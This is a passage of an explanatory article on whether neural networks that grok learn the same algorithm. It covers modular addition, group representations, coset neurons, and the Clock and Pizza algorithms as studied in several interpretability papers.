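# Whether networks that grok learn the same algorithm: the group-operation and Clock and Pizza studies

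## What is the universality hypothesis, and why is it tested on networks that grok?

The universality hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal workings. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and activity. The network acquires this computation through training, which starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network's answers are good. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run. Two runs with different seeds can end up equally accurate, but equal accuracy does not show that they learned the same method.

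*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early test of whether separately trained networks learn the same features. The researchers trained four copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, each from a different random start. All four scored between 58.6% and 58.9% on a separate set of images. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the neuron in another whose activity was most closely correlated with it. Many neurons had a near-perfect match, but others had no close match. In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best match ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The networks shared a core set of features, but some features were learned by only one network.

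Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave the hypothesis its present form in *Zoom In* (2020). They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," but offered this as speculation. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, had turned up in several image networks of different design. They also noted that neurons can be correlated without representing the same feature. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to much the same photographs. A proper test would first establish what the features are, then check whether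 the same ones, connected by the same pattern of weights, appear in many networks.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) splits the hypothesis into two forms. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that networks share common principles, but that each network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

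### What depends on the answer

Interpretability research is slow, and researchers will have to repeat less of it for each new network if the universality hypothesis is true. Olah and colleagues suggested that if the strong form is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new network. Findings from small networks, which are easy to analyze, would carry over to the large ones that people use. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these "stop changing every year." Chughtai and colleagues similarly concluded that without universality, effort should move from small models to automated tools that can work directly on large ones.

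*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a study of modular addition, points out that if small networks trained on one task can learn circuits with nothing in common, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for the same task, and finding them all could be combinatorially hard. Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could continue even if the universality hypothesis were false. Similarly, biologists could still do anatomy if every species had a completely unrelated body plan, but they would study far fewer species.

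Universality is hard to test on language models because nobody has a list of the features a competent one should contain. Researchers mostly rely on scores that measure how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that recurring patterns across many models support weak universality, while the evidence for strong universality is thinner and rests largely on such scores. (They define the weak form as shared algorithms and the strong form as shared internal representations, which differs slightly from the distinction Chughtai and colleagues make.) Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks wider or deeper can inflate similarity scores. Once they corrected for size, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, although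 different networks still tended to place the same inputs close together.

Exact arithmetic avoids this difficulty. Mathematicians already know the structure of the task, so researchers can list the candidate features in advance, then examine a network's internals to see which ones it contains. They can then compare two networks against a known standard as well as against each other. The drawback is that the networks are tiny and the task is artificial.

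### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is addition that wraps around to 0 at a fixed number p, so the numbers run from 0 to p − 1. On a clock, p is 12, and 0 takes the place of the 12 on the dial. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

For p = 113, the full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30% of these entries and kept the rest for testing. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. By about epoch 1,400, the network had memorised the training examples but still did badly on the test sums. Its performance changed little until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%.

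A network groks when it fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on unseen examples only much later, often suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022). One of their networks, trained on division mod 97, took roughly a thousand times as many training steps to reach high accuracy on unseen examples as on the training examples.

Networks that grok are convenient for testing universality because researchers know there is a general method to look for. Memorised answers don't help with new sums, so a network that gets nearly all the unseen sums right must contain some general method. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values. They found that the general method formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still did badly on unseen sums. Over the next few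 thousand epochs, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. The finished network contains little besides the general method, which makes it much easier to interpret than most networks.

### Groups and cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative (moving the brackets doesn't change the result), the set must have an identity element that leaves every element unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. In addition mod 12, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 9 because 3 + 9 = 0.

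The permutations of five objects, meaning the ways to rearrange them, form a group too. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, and combining two means doing one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition, where 10 + 3 equals 3 + 10. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

Some groups contain smaller groups, called subgroups. In addition mod 12, the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup because adding any two of them gives one of the four. Adding 1 to each gives 1, 4, 7 and 10, and adding 2 gives 2, 5, 8 and 11. These two sets and the subgroup itself are the subgroup's cosets, which are equal in size and together contain all twelve numbers. The permutations of five objects divide in the same way into 60 even ones, which an even number of swaps can produce, and 60 odd ones.

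Networks are not given any of this structure. Power and colleagues represented each element by an arbitrary symbol, which did not show the digits of a number or the order of the objects in a permutation. A network had to learn everything about a symbol from how it combined with others. Addition mod 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers mod 97 are therefore the same task for such a network, since renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. The structure can still appear in a trained network's weights. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on the permutations of five objects, the permutations fell into clusters, and each cluster was a coset.

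### Inside the network

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind chatbots. Its three input symbols are a, b and an equals sign. Four of its parts matter here.

The embedding is a lookup table that turns each symbol into a list of 128 learned numbers. Attention then carries information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, where the answer will appear. It computes a weight for each input and adds up the inputs' contributions in those proportions. Because the weights and the contributions both depend on the inputs, attention can in effect multiply one by the other. (The main network in Chughtai and colleagues' work has no attention.) The next layer has 512 ReLU neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs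 into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds numbers by turning them into angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later named this three-step algorithm the Clock to distinguish it from the Pizza, which they found in similar networks. The Pizza averages two points on a circle instead of adding their angles.

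1. The embedding places each input on a circle. The number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency: the number of times the integers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle.
2. Attention and the ReLU layer add the two angles. They do this with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Both require the network to multiply quantities that come from a by quantities that come from b.
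3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c. The logit for c is cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

For 10 + 3 (mod 12) with k = 1, each step of 1 is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. The logit for the answer 1 is cos(0°) = 1. The logits for 0 and 2, each 30° away from 1, are 0.87, and the logit for 7, on the opposite side of the circle, is −1.

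The circle handles wraparound automatically, but the right answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong one, and the gap shrinks as p grows. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Changing the frequency changes which wrong answer comes second, but not the size of the gap. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Adding the two waves brings its total close to 0, while the correct answer, where every wave peaks, gets 2. Two frequencies are still not enough, because an answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 on one and 0.961 on the other, for a total of nearly 2. A few more frequencies lower the scores of the remaining wrong answers. The network in this run used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its logits are approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over those five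 values of k.

The five-wave sum explains 95% of the variation in the logits, and Nanda and colleagues found further support for this description by intervening on the network's output. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, which means the rest of the logits was, on balance, making the predictions worse.

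They then repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed from the first only in the random seed. All four used the same trigonometry, but with different frequencies from the first. One relied on 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another on 40, 44 and 53. Frequency 35, which the first network needed, was not a key frequency in any of the other four.

If a feature is a wave of a particular frequency, networks that settle on different frequencies seem to show weak universality but not strong universality. The failure of strong universality is mild, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant mod 113 maps the addition table to itself while turning each frequency into another. Nothing in the table makes frequency 35 a better choice than 36, so it would be odd if every network settled on the same few. The permutations of five objects are a more demanding test. Their building blocks,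 which play the role of frequencies, differ in size, so Chughtai and colleagues could check whether networks consistently learn the simpler ones rather than the others.

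## Do networks trained on group operations learn one algorithm?

A group representation assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ab: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The group's identity element gets the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

The permutations of five objects have a simple group representation called the sign, which uses the 1 × 1 matrix +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. This works because two odd permutations combine into an even one, just as −1 times −1 is 1. Another representation uses 5 × 5 matrices, which shuffle the five coordinates of a vector the way the permutations shuffle the objects. A vector with five equal coordinates stays the same after any shuffle, so that direction can be separated out, leaving a set of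 4 × 4 matrices called the standard representation.

The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it can't be broken down into smaller ones. Every finite group has a finite list of irreducible group representations, and all its other representations are built from them. The permutations of five objects have seven. The trivial one assigns the number 1 to every permutation, so it is no use for computing anything. The others are the sign, two of size 4, two of size 5 and one of size 6. The two of size 4 are the standard and the standard multiplied by the sign.

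The last ingredient is the character, which is the trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). A d × d matrix in a group representation of this kind has a trace of at most d, and only the identity matrix reaches d. For the 5 × 5 shuffling matrices, the trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place. The character of the standard group representation is one less than this number, so it is 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap and −1 for a permutation that moves everything.

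### Three steps for any group

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group elements as follows:

1. The embedding looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights contain ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate answer c, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The logit for c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the trace is as large as it can be. Wrong answers score lower if different elements have different matrices. The sign representation fails this condition, so it gives 60 answers the same score. It can help another representation but can't solve the task alone.

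The Clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. In addition mod p, the matrix for a has rows (cos wa, −sin wa) and (sin wa, cos wa), which rotates the plane by wa. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The matrix for a + b − c has trace 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's logit. Each frequency is a separate irreducible representation. On this view, a network that adds with five frequencies and a network that combines permutations with the sign and standard representations follow the same procedure with different matrices.

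The second step is the hard one, because ReLU neurons add their inputs and don't multiply them directly. Chughtai and colleagues showed how it works for the sign. Some neurons compute ReLU(s(a) + s(b)) or ReLU(−s(a) − s(b)), where s(a) is the sign of a, and one of these outputs 2 whenever the signs agree. Others compute ReLU(s(a) − s(b)) or ReLU(−s(a) + s(b)), and one of these outputs 2 whenever the signs differ. The output weights add the first pair and subtract the second, which amounts to multiplying the signs. They did not work out the equivalent for larger matrices, and the later dispute is mostly about that case.

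### The main experiment

Their main network has separate lookup tables for a and b (because the order matters), 128 ReLU neurons and 120 logits. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 entries in the multiplication table for the permutations of five objects.

The characters of two representations, the sign and the standard, explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Replacing the logits with this two-character approximation reduced the loss by 70%. Each lookup table used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Seven neurons were devoted to the sign representation and 119 to the standard, and the other two never fired.

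The researchers then removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation. This raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the roughly 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing the corresponding part for the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009. Yet the ρ(ab) term accounts for just 11.3% of the variance of the standard representation's neurons. Most of their activity reflects ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately, and another 12.1% fits none of the three terms.

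These results are compatible because the output weights can leave most of what the neurons encode unused. Deleting the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms left the loss unchanged. This is good evidence that the network depends on a quantity that ρ(ab) describes, but weaker evidence that it computes that quantity by multiplying matrices.

### Which group representations do networks learn?

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition mod 113 and mod 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. They trained both the simple network above and a one-layer transformer, with four seeds each. In every case, a few irreducible group representations explained over 93% of the variance of the embedding and output weights, and removing the ρ(ab) terms severely reduced performance.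 They took this as evidence for weak universality.

The evidence against strong universality came mainly from 50 further runs of the simple network on the permutations of five objects. Most often a network learned two group representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some learned more. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at about equal rates, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simple networks, although they have more parameters.

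The order in which networks learned the representations also varied. They consistently learned the sign representation first, but did not learn the rest strictly in order of size. The researchers had expected networks to prefer small matrices and to stop at size 4, but neither prediction was right. They were also puzzled that networks preferred the standard representation to its equally large partner, which performs better for the same total size of weights. The symmetry of the task can explain a change of frequency in modular addition, but it can't explain the variation here, because no relabelling of the permutations turns one of these group representations into another.

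Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, gave a reason to expect such features. A network's margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, on the input where that gap is smallest. Training with a slight penalty on large weights favours networks that get a large margin with small weights. The researchers studied networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, and proved that in every such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single irreducible group representation. The proof covers the permutations of five objects, and the networks they trained on that group came close to the predicted margin.

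The same theorem implies that every non-trivial group representation appears somewhere in the network, which is not what Chughtai and colleagues found. But it assumes at least 1,190 neurons for this group, and their main network had 128. Some of the variation between seeds may be due to having too few neurons, although they tried between 32 and 256 and saw no noticeable effect on which representations the networks learned.

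Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how training determines which representations a network learns, and they seem at first to disagree. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a simplified network settles on one irreducible group representation. In their experiments, the random starting weights determined which one, and more neurons settled on the larger representations because a random start gives these more weight.

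Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, started from weights close to zero and found that networks learn one group representation at a time, with smaller ones favoured. They call this a form of strong universality. This order would be hard to see in the earlier experiments because the advantage of smaller representations is slight when a network combines only two elements. In that case, with standard inputs, a representation of size 4 gets half the score of one of size 1 on the measure that determines which is learned next. With five elements, it gets a sixteenth.

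One of the two results describes how many neurons learn each group representation, and the other describes which representations the network learns first. They also assume different starting weights. Neither proof covers ReLU networks trained on part of the table, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the variation from seed to seed as an open problem.

### Neurons that track cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They trained 128 networks on the permutations of five objects and 100 on the permutations of six, and examined what a and b each contribute to every neuron before the ReLU. These contributions took only a few distinct values. For the vast majority of neurons, the contributions from a and from b were each almost exactly constant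 on every coset of some subgroup.

The simplest case is a neuron whose inputs depend only on whether the permutations a and b are even or odd. It receives +1 from a if a is even and −1 if a is odd. It receives the opposite from b, −1 if b is even and +1 if b is odd.

| a | b | Sum of contributions | Output after ReLU | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | even |
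| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | odd |

The neuron fires only when ab is odd, but it doesn't fire in the last row, where ab is also odd, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires only in that case. The two outputs add up to 2 when ab is odd and 0 when it is even.

This narrows the answer to 60 permutations. To find the right one, the networks mostly use facts about positions, such as "the object that starts in place 5 ends in place 1." There are 5 × 5 = 25 possible facts of this kind. Exactly five are true of each permutation, one for each starting place, and those five determine it.

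Suppose b acts first and a second. Then b moves the object in place 5 to some place k, and a moves whatever is in some place m to place 1. The object that started in place 5 ends in place 1 only if k and m are the same. In Stander and colleagues' example, a neuron checks this by adding two numbers. It receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from a, depending on whether m is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from b for the same values of k. The sum is zero exactly when k = m. As with even and odd, a partner neuron with reversed signs responds to the negative sums.

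When either neuron fires, the fact is false, and the output weights raise the scores of the answers consistent with that. The right answer gets this increase every time. Any wrong answer sends at least two objects to the wrong place, so it misses the increase at least twice.

Stander and colleagues backed this up with interventions. In 126 of the 128 networks, removing every neuron that did not track cosets had no effect on accuracy. Reversing the sign of the contributions from a alone reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing those from both a and b left it unchanged. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of the negative sums that ReLU sets to zero, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

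They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. In their view, the logits resemble characters because the network is in effect counting the cosets that contain both ab and c. When each coset is the set of permutations that send a given object to a given place, the two descriptions are equivalent, because the standard character of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The logits alone therefore can't show which algorithm the network uses.

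The two studies disagree about how the networks compute their answers internally. Chughtai and colleagues reported that they could recover the representation matrices from the neurons' activity. Stander and colleagues found no lookup table of matrices and no matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also found that neurons tracking the cosets of one subgroup, the ten symmetries of a pentagon, used one representation in some runs and a different one in others. Chughtai and colleagues' method would count these as two circuits, even though they behave identically, so how much networks vary depends partly on the description used to compare them.

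### Five vectors and a proof of accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. It is easiest to picture with four objects, where each standard matrix is 3 × 3 and moves a tetrahedron onto itself by permuting its four corners. With five objects, each standard matrix permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space.

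Each neuron in the circuit corresponds to one of the 25 pairs of these vectors, and each pair corresponds to one position fact. The neurons all measure the vectors along the same line. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example are five such positions. A neuron receives one vector's position from a and the negative of a vector's position from b, so the two cancel when the vectors are the same. Cosets appear because the permutations that leave a given vector in place form a subgroup.

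Written out, with h(u) for the position of the vector u on the line, the circuit's logit for c is

−Σ (u · Mv) × ReLU(h(u) − h(v)), where M = ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)

and the sum runs over all pairs of vectors u and v. If c is the right answer, M is the identity matrix. The pairs with u = v then drop out, because the ReLU is zero. Any two different vectors of length 1 in this arrangement have a dot product of −1/4, so every other pair adds to the score or leaves it alone. If c is wrong, M moves some vectors onto others, and u · Mv is 1 for those pairs. Provided the five positions are all different, at least one vector must move up the line, and its pair now lowers the score.

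This also explains the difference between the standard representation and its partner, whose matrices are the same size. The standard needs five vectors and therefore at least 25 neurons, while its partner needs ten vectors and therefore at least 100. Wu and colleagues point out that the order of popularity in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs matches the number of vectors each representation needs. Matrix size was therefore the wrong measure of simplicity, and the choice of representation is less arbitrary than it looked, though it still varies with the seed.

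Two accounts had already fitted much of the same evidence, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test of their own account. They turned the explanation into a proof that a given network is accurate. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so checking it on one input is enough to check it on all of them. The program then works out how far the real network's logits could stray from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads in the ideal network by more than that amount, the real network must get that input right. The proportion of inputs that pass is a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. An explanation is good by this standard if the bound is high and the program is faster than trying all 14,400 inputs.

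They ran the program on 100 networks trained on the permutations of five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. A version based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, because the coset account doesn't specify the sizes of the contributions or the output weights, so the program had to use worst-case values for them.

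A bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the account may have been too pessimistic. But they also ran interventions like those of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be working by cosets alone, and got results in the same direction. Such interventions are therefore weaker support for the coset account than they seem.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation also gave no useful bound for roughly half of the networks. All the networks they examined had neurons that used a single irreducible group representation and tracked cosets, but many of those the explanation failed on combined these neurons differently. In some, the neurons did not all measure the vectors along the same line. These networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some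 of the pairs of vectors were missing, and Wu and colleagues could only speculate about how the network made up for them.

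## What are the Clock and the Pizza, and when does a network learn each?

The Clock needs to multiply one input by the other, which ordinary attention can do. Zhong and colleagues trained networks whose attention was fixed so that it could not multiply. These networks still learned modular addition by using the Pizza, which doesn't require that multiplication.

### The Pizza step by step

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, as in the Clock.
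2. The network averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them.
3. The ReLU layer doubles the midpoint's angle.
4. The output weights compare the doubled angle with the angle of every candidate answer c.

For example, 7 + 6 = 1 (mod 12). On the clock face, 7 is at 210° and 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint is at 195°. Doubling that angle gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

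The sum 10 + 3 has the same answer, but its midpoint is on the other side of the centre. Since 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, the midpoint is at 15°, halfway along the shorter arc between them. Doubling 15° also gives 30°. Directions half a turn apart always coincide after doubling, because the half turn becomes a full turn.

The midpoints of all pairs with a given answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza.

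The algebra shows what else the midpoint contains. Its coordinates are

x = (cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2)

y = (sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint's direction depends on a + b, which determines the answer. Its distance from the centre depends on a − b, which is irrelevant.

The network can double the angle using absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. So for a midpoint (x, y), |x| − |y| approximates the cosine of the doubled angle, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Turning the axes by 45° gives a similar approximation for the sine, with the same scaling: (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 7 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.93, −0.25), and the two formulas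 give 0.68 and 0.35. The resulting point is at about 27°, and the nearest number on the clock face is 1, at 30°.

Comparing this point with each candidate answer gives the logit for c:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The Clock's logit is the second factor alone. The Pizza's extra factor is 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the Pizza's logit for the right answer exceeds its highest logit for a wrong answer by 0.13 in the first sum and 0.03 in the second.

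The factor is zero for some sums. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre. The answers are 8 and 10, but the ReLU layer receives the same point for both sums, so the later layers produce the same output for both.

### Why one circle is not enough

When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A network can handle these pairs by using several circles, since different pairs are nearly opposite at different frequencies. The main Pizza network in Zhong and colleagues' study, trained with p = 59, relied on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 10, the extra factor is 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but 0.93 at frequency 17.

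The researchers tested this by keeping one circle of the embedding at a time. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4% according to the main text, although a footnote gives 99.7%.

The embedding also contained three weaker circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main three. Doubling the frequency makes opposite points coincide. At frequency 2, the clock numbers 1 and 7 are both at 60°, so their midpoint is also at 60°, as far from the centre as possible. The opposite direction is 240°, where 8, the right answer, sits on an ordinary clock face. For 2 and 8, the midpoint is at 120° and the opposite direction is 300°, the ordinary position of 10. The network can therefore get the right answer if its output weights favour the number opposite the midpoint.

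The network was 100% accurate with all six circles. The weaker circles seem to matter more early in training. After 600 epochs of one run, removing a weaker circle reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, while removing all three weaker circles from the finished network reduced it by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Evidence from two networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, which they called Model A and Model B. Both trained for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums. Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, attention always gives the two inputs equal weight, so all it can do is add their embeddings together. The researchers concluded that Model A uses the Pizza and Model B uses the Clock. (One sentence of the paper has them the wrong way round.)

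Their first measure, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to the two inputs, a and b. For each input, they calculated how much the logit would change if each number in its embedding changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is called a gradient. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the gradients should be identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, and the similarity would average 0 if the network followed the formula perfectly.

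Gradient symmetry was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. Model A's high symmetry clearly shows that it is not using the Clock, but is weaker evidence that it uses the Pizza, because a network that adds its inputs' embeddings at the start will have nearly symmetric gradients whatever it does next.

Distance irrelevance is more specific. It measures whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b, as it does in the Pizza because of the extra factor. The researchers grouped the sums by a − b, averaged the standard deviations of the right answers' logits within each group, and divided the result by the standard deviation over all sums. A score of 0 means that a − b fully determines the logit, and a score near 1 means that it makes almost no difference. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. The researchers treated scores below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza, and relied on this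 measure when the two conflicted.

An ideal Clock would give every right answer the same logit, so in a Clock network this measure detects only departures from the ideal. When the researchers isolated one of Model B's circles, the right answer's logit varied with a + b, which the formula does not predict. They suspected that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but compares the result with the candidate answers less precisely.

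The most direct test compared each formula with the logits. After isolating each of Model A's three main circles, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits for all possible answers, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas differ only in the extra factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75% does not mean that Model A is partly a Clock.

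### How the ReLU layer doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues traced the doubling through the weights of one network without attention. The network used about 44 neurons for its first circle, and their combined output closely followed a wave in twice the midpoint's angle. But the combination was more complicated than the four absolute values above, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain why it worked.

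Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a simple description. They trained 151 networks with constant attention, again with p = 59, that differed only in the seed. Each neuron measures how far the midpoint lies in one particular direction φ, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output weights then favour the answers whose angle is close to 2φ. The neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The exact area, over a full turn of φ, is

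∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 − φ)) × cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's logit times a constant. Multiplying by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the Pizza's logit. In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons was within 3% to 5% of the exact area. The pattern was not equally clean everywhere. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and for 82% of the frequencies in those networks the error was below 10%.

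Yip and colleagues also got a puzzling result when they fitted the formulas to their main network's complete logits, without isolating circles. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula.

The cause was a weaker wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave plays the same role as the weaker circles in Model A. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits, which helps the right answer most when the inputs are opposite and the Pizza's own factor is zero, so the logits depend much less on a − b. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute value's contribution, the fits reversed to 99% for the Pizza formula and 85% for the Clock formula. A network can therefore use the Pizza internally and still produce logits that look like the Clock's.

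### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention to find out when networks switch from one algorithm to the other. The attention rate sets the blend, from 0 (the constant attention of Model A) to 1 (the ordinary attention of Model B). They trained many one-layer networks with attention rates drawn at random from this range.

Networks with circular embeddings mostly scored as Pizzas at low attention rates and as Clocks at high rates. The rate at which this changed depended on width, the number of values a network uses to represent each symbol. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since attention weights are still single numbers.

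If that trend continues, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tried this at width 1,024 and, after several attempts, got a network with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetry of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by both measures. So a network does not always learn the Clock when its attention can multiply.

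The scores shift gradually between the two algorithms, which led the researchers to suspect that some networks were hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The balance can also change during training. In one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared in the logits early on and then faded.

Removing attention altogether does not always lead to the Pizza. One-layer networks without attention that placed the two embeddings side by side, instead of adding them, tended to have high distance irrelevance and non-circular embeddings. Adding the embeddings before doing anything else with them seems to be what favours the Pizza.

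These results depend on the two measures sorting networks correctly. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, which argues that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm, recalculated both measures over every combination of a, b and c. Neither measure always separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention.

### Do different runs learn different algorithms?

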